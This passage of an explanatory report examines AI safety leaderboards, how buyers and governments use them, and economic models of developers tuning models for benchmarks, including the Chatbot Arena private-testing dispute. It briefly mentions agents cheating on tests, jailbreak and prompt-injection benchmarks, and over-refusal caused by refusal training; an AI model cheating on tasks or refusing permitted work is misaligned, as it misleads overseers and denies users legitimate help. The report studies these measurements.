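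Microsoft also added five narrower leaderboards. Three split the HarmBench results into standard harms, harms that depend on context, and copyright. The other two ranked models on how well they detect hate speech and how much they know about subjects relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. A higher score is better on the hate speech test, but on the knowledge test it means the model knows more about dangerous subjects, so a buyer who assumed that higher was always better would misread that ranking.

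Liu acknowledged that no single public benchmark covers every aspect of safety, that many benchmarks no longer distinguish between the best models, and that some don't match the risk they are supposed to measure. The announcement included no figures on whether customers used the rankings. Microsoft is in a good position to find out, because it runs both the catalogue and the service through which customers use the models.

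Hugging Face, a RiskRubric partner and a site where developers share models, announced the ratings to its users in September 2025. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) recommends that teams set a minimum total score, "e.g. 75", before they buy or deploy a model, to keep unusually weak models out.

At the time, total scores ranged from 47 to 94 with a median of 81, so more than half of the rated models would have met a minimum score of 75. That is a fairly mild filter, which would exclude the lowest-scoring models but let the buyer choose among the rest on price, quality or anything else.

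A total can also hide a serious weakness. The first version of RiskRubric gave safety, meaning mainly whether a model produces harmful content, 15% of the weight. The rest went to security, privacy, reliability, transparency and reputation. Suppose a model scores 85 in all of those areas but only 20 on safety. If the total is a simple weighted average, it comes to:

0.85 × 85 + 0.15 × 20 = 75.25

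This model passes. In June 2026, Catteddu announced new weights, with safety at 16% and a new area, excessive agency, in place of reputation. If the model also scores 85 on excessive agency, its total becomes:

0.84 × 85 + 0.16 × 20 = 74.6

The model now fails, although it behaves the same as before. A buyer who mainly cares about harmful content would do better to set a separate minimum score for it. Hugging Face says RiskRubric lets users filter by area, so a healthcare company could screen models on privacy. A contract with a pass mark would also need to specify the date of the score, because the Cloud Security Alliance says it scores each model daily.

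Catteddu writes that the first version showed the grades to be useful in procurement. That may well be true, but Catteddu names no buyer that used them and no vendor that lost a sale because of them. The suggested threshold shows how a score could affect a purchase, but no one has yet counted how often scores do.

### What public buyers have to ask for

Governments could give rankings much more influence than a catalogue can, because a rule on public purchasing can bind hundreds of buyers at once. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets such rules for federal agencies, and two of its 2025 memoranda cover buying AI.

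OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies to test the systems vendors offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before they choose one. Contracts must also let the agency keep checking the system after purchase, for example every quarter. When an agency runs its own independent evaluation, it must use test data it has defined itself. Those data should be inaccessible to the vendor and resemble what the system will meet in real use.

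This is almost the opposite of choosing a model from a public leaderboard. A benefits office that wants a model to sort applications would test it on realistic applications that the vendor has never seen. The model's rank on a test of how it handles chemical weapons requests would be little evidence of whether it sorts applications correctly. The rule does have a gap, since an agency may let the vendor run the tests instead. In that case the agency must watch closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to check, if practicable.

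OMB also encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards set by the agency before releasing a new version into a government system, and to return to the old version if the new one falls short.

The other memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), has a narrower aim. It implements President Trump's order that language models the government buys must be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. These cards often contain benchmark scores and a list of known risks.

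An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results of bias tests, for benchmark scores on honesty, helpfulness or accuracy, and about which outputs the developer's filters block. Safety leaderboards cover much of this too, but the agency's purpose is to check for political bias and falsehood. The agency has to ask for a system card, but it doesn't have to reject a vendor whose card reports poor resistance to jailbreaks.

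A footnote allows agencies to use the same documents more broadly when they compare offers, as long as the invitation to vendors includes the relevant criteria. An agency could therefore announce that jailbreak resistance will count for a tenth of the marks and score it from the system cards, relying on tests that the developers ran themselves.

The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) covered the requirements in a policy letter to its buyers that May. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

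The nonprofit Open Contracting Partnership advises public bodies in many countries on purchasing. Its *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, which is not binding, suggests that buyers consider a model's robustness, known failure modes, security features and handling of bias.

| Guidance | Test evidence | Minimum safety score | Public ranking named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, April 2025 | Agencies must test offers where practicable | None | None |
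| OMB, December 2025 | Agencies must request cards and may request benchmark scores | None | None |
| Open Contracting Partnership | Suggested as a criterion | None | None |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, has drafted a standard clause for AI vendors called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It published the first draft in March and a revision on 17 June. The revision focuses on government data that pass through language models. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), it covers data protection, intellectual property and ethical development. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 20 July.

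GSA also runs something closer to a leaderboard. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several developers before they buy. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, told a conference that the platform offers "head-to-head model comparisons" and shows agencies the scores (FedScoop, 2025). Officials told FedScoop that before agencies can test a model there, GSA evaluates its safety (for example, whether it produces hate speech), how well it answers questions, and how it copes with deliberate attacks.

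Like Microsoft's catalogue, USAi shows safety results to people who are about to choose a model. But one of the officials stressed that agencies could define the "best" model by cost, speed, usability or sensitivity to bias, so a good safety result is only one of several reasons to pick a model. In March 2026, GSA announced it would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute, on more consistent tests for the platform. The free trial has since ended, and GSA plans to charge agencies for a shared service.

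If many agencies come to rely on USAi, developers will have a reason to do well on GSA's tests. For now, a developer that wants federal contracts has to supply documents and let agencies test its systems. Neither memorandum directly rewards it for ranking first on a public safety leaderboard.

### When a buyer objects to the limits

The US government's best-known rejection of an AI vendor in 2026 was over limits the vendor wanted to keep on the use of its model. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

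On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

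The same company received the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index of company conduct. The case shows that a buyer can want the opposite of what a safety-minded publisher would reward. If a developer keeps control over how customers use its model, an outside expert may consider it responsible, but a general who needs the model to work in a war may consider it unreliable. There is no sign that the Pentagon consulted the index or any other safety ranking, so the case doesn't show that a good grade reduces sales.

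The dispute may also have influenced wider purchasing rules. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that GSA released its first draft clause after the government's public break with Anthropic. But GSA was already working under OMB's instructions to improve how agencies buy AI.

Military purchases are unusual, and few companies need a model for weapons or surveillance, but milder conflicts between a buyer's needs and safety rankings could be common. A security firm that tests its clients' networks may prefer a model that helps with hacking. That help would probably lower the model's score on a safety leaderboard, so the firm could see a worse score as a reason to buy.

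### How to isolate the effect of a rank

None of the demand studies described here includes a safety score, so none can isolate the effect of a safety rank on sales. Adding a score wouldn't be enough, because a new model often arrives with better capability, a lot of publicity and a better safety score all at once, and any of these could raise its sales.

A good test needs a rank that changes while the model stays the same. Publishers create such cases whenever they revise their formulas. RiskRubric's new weights could push some models below 75 and leave similar models above it, as in the example of 75.25 and 74.6. A researcher could then compare how usage changed in the two groups:

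effect of the lower score = change for models that fell below 75 − change for similar models that stayed above

Suppose usage of the downgraded models fell by 12% in the following two months and usage of the others fell by 9%. The estimated effect would be a drop of 3 percentage points, because the 9% would reflect things that affected both groups, such as the release of a popular new model. The comparison would fail if customers had never seen the scores, or if a developer changed its prices at the same time.

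Microsoft could run a cleaner experiment by showing its safety chart to a random half of its customers and comparing which models the two halves use. That would measure the effect of displaying the scores, which is what a publisher most needs to know. Companies often test website changes this way.

The launch of two safety leaderboards on 1 December 2026 offers another chance to test whether buyers respond to safety rankings. It gave customers new results for many models they were already using, and some results were much worse than others. When Demirer and colleagues collected their data, OpenRouter's model pages showed usage for the previous 90 days. If the pages still do, a researcher has until about the end of February 2027 to save at least some usage figures from before the launch.

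## What does a ranking reward developers for doing?

A ranking rewards a developer for scoring higher than its rivals, however it gets the extra points. If training for the test costs less than making the model safer, the developer gains more by doing that. Economic theory gives fairly precise conditions for when training for the test is more profitable and when real improvement is. The arguments here depend on a higher rank bringing in more money, which nobody has yet shown for safety rankings.

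### A race that doesn't settle

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats a leaderboard as a game between one publisher and several developers. The publisher first announces how it will test the models. The developers then simultaneously choose how much to spend on test-specific tuning, which is training aimed at a benchmark's kind of task or format without using its actual questions.

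Each model has a latent quality, meaning how good it really is at what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The developers know it, but the publisher sees only the score, which depends on both latent quality and tuning. A developer's utility, or net gain, is:

utility = reward for its rank − cost of its tuning

Tuning raises the score but leaves latent quality unchanged, so it doesn't benefit the buyer. Chen and colleagues ask whether this game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer could do better by changing only its own. Without one, at least one developer always has a reason to change its spending.

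In an invented example, developer A's model starts at 80 points and developer B's at 78. Each extra point costs 1 unit of money, first place pays 10 units and second place pays nothing. A wins ties.

Suppose A finishes first. Any money B spent was wasted, so B would do better to spend nothing and stay at 78. A would then spend nothing too, because 80 already beats 78. But if neither spends, B can spend 2.1 units to reach 80.1 and win 10.

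Suppose instead that B finishes first. A would do better to spend nothing and stay at 80, and B would then spend only enough to get just past 80. But then A can retake first place by spending a fraction of a unit. So whatever the two developers spend, at least one would do better by spending a different amount.

If they took turns, they would outbid each other until they reached 88 points, when B would have to spend more than the prize to stay in front. B would give up, A would go back to spending nothing on its next model, and the bidding would start again.

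The paper's abstract says that current benchmarks generally lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, but the proofs cover only developers who each choose a fixed amount of tuning. The example does have an equilibrium if the developers choose at random. Each spends nothing with a probability of 20%, and otherwise picks a final score at random between 80 and 88. The weaker model then comes first 48% of the time, so a buyer who trusted the ranking would do little better than by tossing a coin. Together, the developers spend an average of 8 units competing for a prize of 10.

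### When the order is right

The race settles only if nobody would profit from overtaking the model directly above. Chen and colleagues' condition, which has to hold for every rank *r* below the first, is:

cost of overtaking the model at rank *r* − 1 ≥ reward at rank *r* − 1 − reward at rank *r*

In the example, overtaking costs B about 2 units and earns it 10, so the condition fails. If first place earned B only 1.5, B wouldn't try to overtake, and neither developer would spend anything.

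When the condition holds, no developer spends anything on tuning. The developer in last place gets the same reward whatever it spends, so it spends nothing. The next one up already beats it without tuning, so it spends nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every developer above it. The scores then depend only on latent quality, so the ranking is correct.

A weaker model couldn't stay above a better one in a stable outcome. Chen and colleagues assume that the extra tuning a weaker model needs to match a better one doesn't shrink as scores rise. Raising the better model to the weaker model's score would therefore take no more tuning than raising the weaker model over the same range. If the higher place justified that tuning for the weaker model's developer, it would justify it for the better model's developer too.

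The condition also shows where in the ranking developers have the most reason to tune. If only first place brings a reward, that is at the top. If buyers shortlist the top five, it is around fifth and sixth place. If rewards fall gradually from one rank to the next, developers have less reason to tune at any rank. (In places the paper attributes the race to flat rewards, but its theorem shows that large gaps in reward between ranks cause it.) Models with nearly equal scores are also easy to overtake, so a benchmark that hardly separates the leading models encourages tuning.

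Moving up a place in a safety ranking could bring developers almost no reward now. If buyers give these rankings little attention, this theory predicts that developers will do little tuning for them, and the problem would grow only as the rankings became more influential.

Random variation in scores can also reduce developers' incentive to tune for a benchmark. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) analyse a contest between two developers whose scores vary by chance. They note that the contest can have a stable outcome only if chance matters enough relative to the prize. Suppose the scores in the example have a standard deviation of 3 points. An extra point then raises a developer's chance of winning by at most 9.4 percentage points. That is worth 0.94 units, less than the point costs, so neither developer tunes. But B still comes first about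 32% of the time by luck, which makes the ranking less informative for buyers.

### Tuning every model before the test

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose that the publisher tune every model on the same task data before testing it, much as a teacher might give every pupil the same practice papers before an exam. They call this tune-before-test. A developer that has already tuned its model gains little from having done so, because the other models catch up. Each extra round of tuning also raises the score by less than the last.

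They tried this with five sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using size as a stand-in for latent quality. The test was Winogrande, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. After tuning each model for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step, they fitted curves to the scores and calculated how much more tuning a model would need to overtake the one above it.

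Without the publisher's tuning, 18 training steps (144 examples) were enough to change the ranking's order. Once the publisher has tuned every model for 3,000 steps, changing the order would take at least 384,668 more steps (about 3 million examples).

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The higher figure comes from extending the curves to more than 100 times the length of the longest training run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differed much more in size than close rivals on a real leaderboard would differ in quality. On HellaSwag, another of their nine benchmarks, no amount of tuning let a smaller model catch up with a larger one.

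However, publishers may need far fewer than 3,000 steps. By the paper's rule of thumb, if a higher place were worth 1,000 steps of effort to a developer, about four steps of common tuning would be enough to stabilise even the hardest pair.

The publisher also has to choose the training data, and the choice can change the scores a lot. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Some benchmarks have no official training data.

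Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one example with a known answer. After learning from it, the model practises on the benchmark's questions without seeing the correct answers, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. The choice of example changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1%. The method also nearly closed an average gap of about 27 points between a base model and versions that others had fine-tuned for reasoning, which suggests much of the gap came from familiarity with the type of test. But models trained on a stronger model's answers kept a consistent lead, so some of the improvement was real.

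Both methods change the model itself. A publisher can do that with an open-weight model, but it can tune GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 only if the developer provides a way. This is a serious limit because proprietary models hold many of the top places on current safety leaderboards.

Even with full access, tune-before-test would be a poor fit for most safety tests. It suits capability tests, which can reasonably measure what a model could do with some practice, but a safety buyer needs to know how a model behaves in the version and configuration that customers receive. If a publisher trained every model to refuse thousands of harmful requests, most would probably refuse nearly everything on the test, and a model that customers can easily misuse would look about as safe as the rest.

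Wang and Heckel's method could be even worse for this purpose. If a model usually helps with harmful requests, the training would reward it for helping, because that would be its most common response.

### Paying for a pass mark

A buyer can stop the race by rewarding a minimum score instead of a rank. In the example, suppose the buyer pays 10 units to every developer whose model reaches 85 points. A spends 5 units and keeps 5, while B spends 7 and keeps 3. Both stop at 85, and the outcome is stable because a lower score would lose the payment and a higher one would cost more without earning more.

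Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* for a regulator that approves every model above a threshold. Developers do just enough to pass, or don't take part if passing would cost them more than approval is worth. In the example, B would drop out if the pass mark were above 88, and A if it were above 90.

A stable outcome isn't necessarily less wasteful. The developers now spend 12 units, compared with an average of 8 in the unpredictable race, although the buyer is also paying out twice as much. They could spend all 12 on test-specific tuning. The buyer can no longer tell from the scores that A's model is better, because both models score 85.

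A low pass mark may have no effect. More than half of the models on RiskRubric already met the minimum score of 75 that Hugging Face suggested, so that threshold gave their developers no reason to improve them.

Bornstein and colleagues propose adding a bonus for any model that passes and also beats a randomly chosen rival that passed. If a developer values the bonus at *v*, and *F*(*z*) is the chance that a rival values it at less than *z*, the developer's best extra spending above the pass mark is:

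extra spending = *v* × *F*(*v*) − ∫ *F*(*z*) d*z*, with the integral from 0 to *v*

Suppose developers value the bonus at anything from 0 to 4 units, with every value equally likely. A developer that values it at 4 spends 2 units beyond the pass mark, and one that values it at 2 spends half a unit. These spending levels are stable because no developer knows exactly how much a rival values the bonus. If A and B knew each other's values, as in the earlier example, the race would start again above 85.

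The proposal gives developers a reason to go past the minimum. But Bornstein and colleagues assume that a single score measures compliance and that money spent on raising it makes the model more compliant. They leave out spending that raises the score without making the model more compliant, which is the main worry about leaderboards.

### What the score leaves out

A developer's safety team does many jobs, and a leaderboard measures only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the classic economic analysis of this problem, discusses a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of the plan feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills in the test. Some teachers might also cheat. In 1989, one in South Carolina was caught giving pupils answers to questions on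 a statewide test.

Their formal example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. For a fixed fee, the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so divides it as the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, only hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the builder spends every hour on speed. If the job is worthless without care, the owner does best by offering no bonus.

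Suppose a safety team has 10 weeks to divide between resisting jailbreaks, which a leaderboard measures, and making the agent report its own mistakes, which the leaderboard doesn't measure. Suppose the benefit to customers is the number of weeks spent on one task multiplied by the number spent on the other. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. Because of the leaderboard, the company adds an eleventh week, but the team spends 9 weeks on jailbreaks and 2 on reporting, so the benefit falls to 9 × 2 = 18. Customers are worse off even though the company does more safety work and its score rises.

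The builder result depends on strong assumptions. An hour on one task has to replace an hour on the other exactly, and the unmeasured task has to be essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, which is easier to read if we ignore risk:

best reward for the measured task = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of slightly more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra work on the unmeasured task rises as the team does more of it.

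Suppose both benefits are 10. If the tasks compete for the same engineers and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5, the best reward is 5, half of what the measured work is worth by itself. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best reward is 15. So a ranking of how often agents cheat could do a lot of good if the work that stops cheating also makes agents report more honestly, but it could do harm if it only takes engineers away from work on honest reporting.

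A publisher can't set this reward directly, because buyers decide how much a rank is worth. It can choose what to measure, but it can only test for problems it knows about. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of tasks can't guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out tasks that matter, such as "an unknown dimension of safety". This holds even if no test question leaks. Private tests drawn at random give developers a reason to prepare more broadly, but the benefit shrinks as developers learn what the publisher tends to ask.

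### How much each test should count

A publisher that runs several tests still has to combine them if it wants one ranking. Many benchmarks simply take the average, which gives every question the same weight. Haupt and colleagues adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to work out better weights. With many questions, their answer is:

*v*\* = (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*Mw*

Here *w* lists how much society values improvement on each question, *M* describes how cheaply developers can improve on them, Σ describes how much the results vary by chance, and *r* is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. *M* also records when the same work improves several results at once. With only one question, the formula becomes:

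best weight = *w* × *x* / (*x* + *rs*)

where *x* is how easy the question is to improve on and *s* is its noise. Suppose two separate tests each have a value of 10 and an *x* of 4, and *r* is 1. If the noise is 1, the best weight is 8. If it is 4, the best weight is 5. The noisy test should count for less because a developer may spend a lot on it and see no gain in its score.

Haupt and colleagues also estimated the cheapest way to improve on each question in a set of common capability benchmarks. Fine-tuning on example answers was cheapest for 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning for 35.4% and more pretraining for 14.3%. The questions that needed more pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve on as those that needed fine-tuning. Ranking models by a plain average therefore encourages developers to work on whatever they can improve cheaply with fine-tuning. These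 estimates come from models far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact shares may be different for leading models.

In the formula, society's benefit depends on the scores themselves, so tuning a model to a specific test counts as a real improvement. This weakness matters a lot for safety. If developers can easily raise a jailbreak score by blocking a few named attacks, the formula may give that test more weight because its score is easy to improve. The publisher would have to correct for this by lowering *w*. Haupt and colleagues based their values of *w* on a survey of what 1,500 workers want from AI. They say these values leave out safety effects on other people, so the values can't be used as weights for a safety leaderboard.

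### When real improvement is the cheapest route

In Chen and colleagues' game, developers can't improve latent quality, so all their spending goes on tuning. Real developers can make their models safer, and a ranking will reward them for it if every other way of getting the same score costs more:

cost of reaching score *s* through real improvement < cost of reaching *s* in any other way

Making the model safer has to be the easiest way to reach any score a developer might aim for. If it is, even a developer that cares only about its rank will make its model safer.

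It is easier to make a ranking reward real improvement rather than gaming when it combines several tests. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a student who can study, cheat in the exam or copy homework from the internet. Cheating raises only the exam mark and copying raises only the homework mark, but studying raises both. If the teacher counts both marks, studying may be the best use of the student's time even if cheating is a quicker way to raise the exam mark.

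Suppose one unit of real work raises the result on test *i* by *a*ᵢ, and one unit of another activity *j* raises it by *b*ⱼᵢ. A publisher can make real work the developer's best choice if and only if there are no amounts *y*ⱼ ≥ 0 of the other activities for which:

Σⱼ *y*ⱼ < 1 and Σⱼ *y*ⱼ*b*ⱼᵢ ≥ *a*ᵢ for every test *i*

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no mix of other activities can match real work on every test with less effort, a weighted sum of the test results is enough for the publisher to reward real work. They assume that a better result on a test never lowers the overall score.

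Suppose a month of real safety work raises a model's results on a jailbreak test and a cheating test by 3 points each. A month of tuning for either test raises its result by 5 points and leaves the other test's result unchanged. Matching the real work through tuning would take 3/5 + 3/5 = 1.2 months, so the condition holds. The publisher still has to choose suitable weights.

| Weight on the jailbreak test | Overall gain from a month of real work | Overall gain from a month of tuning for the jailbreak test |
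|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Real work is the better option only if each test has between 40% and 60% of the weight. A developer whose customers look only at the jailbreak column is in the bottom row, where tuning is much more rewarding. If tuning became easy enough to raise a result by 7 points a month, matching the real work would take only about 0.86 months, and no choice of weights would make real work the better option.

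Some safety tests probably come closer to meeting the condition than others. Blocking FAR.AI's generated prompts one by one would be a lot of work, and the easiest way to do well across all of Gray Swan's cheating scenarios may be to train an agent that generally doesn't cheat. By contrast, teaching a model to refuse HarmBench's 400 public requests would take very little work. But these are guesses, since only developers know how much work each approach takes. Most of the evidence on which route developers take comes from capability leaderboards.

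### Where the theory doesn't fit safety

Chen and colleagues' result about correct rankings holds only if a correct order exists. They base the idea of a single latent quality on evidence that one general factor explains much of the variation in capability scores. They also allow for several qualities but combine them using the benchmark's own weights, so a ranking is then correct only for those weights.

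Safety results give less reason to expect a single correct order. Google's newest Gemini models are strong on prompt injection but weak on cheating, so a company whose agent reads web pages all day and one whose agent looks after build servers could reasonably disagree about whether to rank them above OpenAI's. Even if no developer tuned its models for the test, a single ranking would still be wrong for at least one of these buyers.

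Chen and colleagues also assume that more tuning never lowers a score, and that a better model stays ahead however much tuning all the models get. But training a model to refuse more can cause over-refusal, which lowers its score on an index like Artificial Analysis's. And if every model can learn to refuse all the harmful requests in a test, they will all get the same score whatever their latent quality.

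Moving up a safety leaderboard could lose a developer money if it sells to security firms or military buyers, who may want a model with fewer limits.

Developers would do some safety work without a ranking, for reasons such as avoiding lawsuits or protecting their reputation, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder would do some work without a bonus. A ranking could therefore do harm even without causing a race, by drawing that work away from problems that no leaderboard measures.

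## Did capability leaderboards change what developers train for?

Capability leaderboards changed what at least one developer trained for. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The score came from a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The other evidence is less direct. Large developers privately tested many versions of their models on the site, and rivals have improved most in the skills where they were behind, but both could have happened without anyone training for the ranking. This evidence shows what some developers will do when a ranking matters to them, but none of it comes from safety leaderboards.

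### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or call a tie. Counting wins wouldn't give a fair ranking, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate strength from paired contests. If two models have ratings *R*(A) and *R*(B), then:

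chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

Arena's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should beat B 64% of the time. If B also leads model C by 100 points, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has ever compared the two directly.

The leading models have similar ratings. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model won only 58% of its contests with the model in 20th place. This implies a gap of about 56 rating points, or roughly 3 per place, so a developer can gain several places from a small increase in its rating. In theory, developers have the most reason to tune for the test when ratings are this close.

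### Trying out versions in private

Developers can enter unreleased models on Arena under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used this option, as part of an audit of 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private models, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025.

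Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. In 2024 Cohere noticed that its Aya Expanse model was appearing in fewer contests than proprietary models. It complained to the organisers and then began the study. Others on the team work at universities and at the Allen Institute for AI, which also builds models. The paper discloses that some of the researchers had submitted models, but Cohere would also gain from several of the reforms the paper proposes.

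Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main one. The startup Reka had one, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best one will usually get a higher score than a developer that enters one. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, then on average:

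best score = average score + *k* × *s*

Here *k* rises with the number of versions, from about 1.5 for 10 to 1.9 for 20 and 2.0 for 27. The first few versions therefore bring most of the gain.

How much this matters depends on the standard deviation, *s*, and the paper is inconsistent about it. A summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, while the fuller account gives about 50 points for 20. The first figure requires an *s* of about 65 points and the second about 27, so they can't both describe the same simulation.

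In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the publisher (then called LMArena) objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the simulation had nothing to do with real Arena scores. It calculated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. At roughly 3 points per place, even 11 points could temporarily move a model up three or four places near the top.

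Singh and colleagues also tried it on LMArena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

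LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals did overlap by a wide margin, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can hide the lower-scoring copy and publish the higher-scoring one gains four places from noise.

New votes will correct that kind of luck, but if voters really prefer one version of Aya-Vision-32B, that version will keep its higher score. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best models. That is fair if Arena's voters want the same things as the developer's customers. If they don't, the developer has picked the version that suits the test, even though it has done no extra training.

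The two sides also disagreed about whether LMArena treated developers equally. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy for a few preferred companies. LMArena pointed out that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and said that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It added that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including image models, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The rule may well have been open to every developer, while only some knew how much testing it allowed.

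Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions each developer could test at once, for example to three. LMArena announced milder plans. It would say explicitly that every developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. A developer that tested 10 would avoid the label, although by the formula above it would already get about three quarters of the benefit of testing 27.

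Hays and colleagues report that private testing was still available in March 2026. They argue that developers can't benefit from lucky scores in private tests if the public rating uses only votes cast after release.

### Who gets the votes and prompts

Arena also gives developers data to train on. A developer that runs its own model for the site can collect every prompt that visitors send that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer has to rely on public data or ask LMArena for a fifth of the data on its models.

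Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of contests its models took part in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7%. The shares differed partly because the site showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Private testing also increased a developer's share. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

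LMArena said it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest laboratories often have several of them. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models, saying that all open models together had 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release things like training data. Their two groups total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

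The data is useful for training because visitors repeat some prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025. A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts therefore has a fair idea of what its models will be tested on the following month.

To see how much such data could help, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same amount of training, changing only the share of examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

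| Training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. If human voters agreed with GPT-4o, that increase would add about 200 points on Arena's scale.

LMArena rejected that comparison because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings, but that correlation doesn't establish whether a model trained to do well on ArenaHard would rise by the same amount on Arena. The experiment does show that training on Arena data can make a model much better at Arena's kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable, though not that Google, OpenAI or anyone else trained a model this way.

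The researchers' last complaint was that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. Their absence can distort the ratings because the questions change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that is good at Russian but left the contests early would keep a rating that is too low. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order of all four. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

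### The Maverick that Meta didn't release

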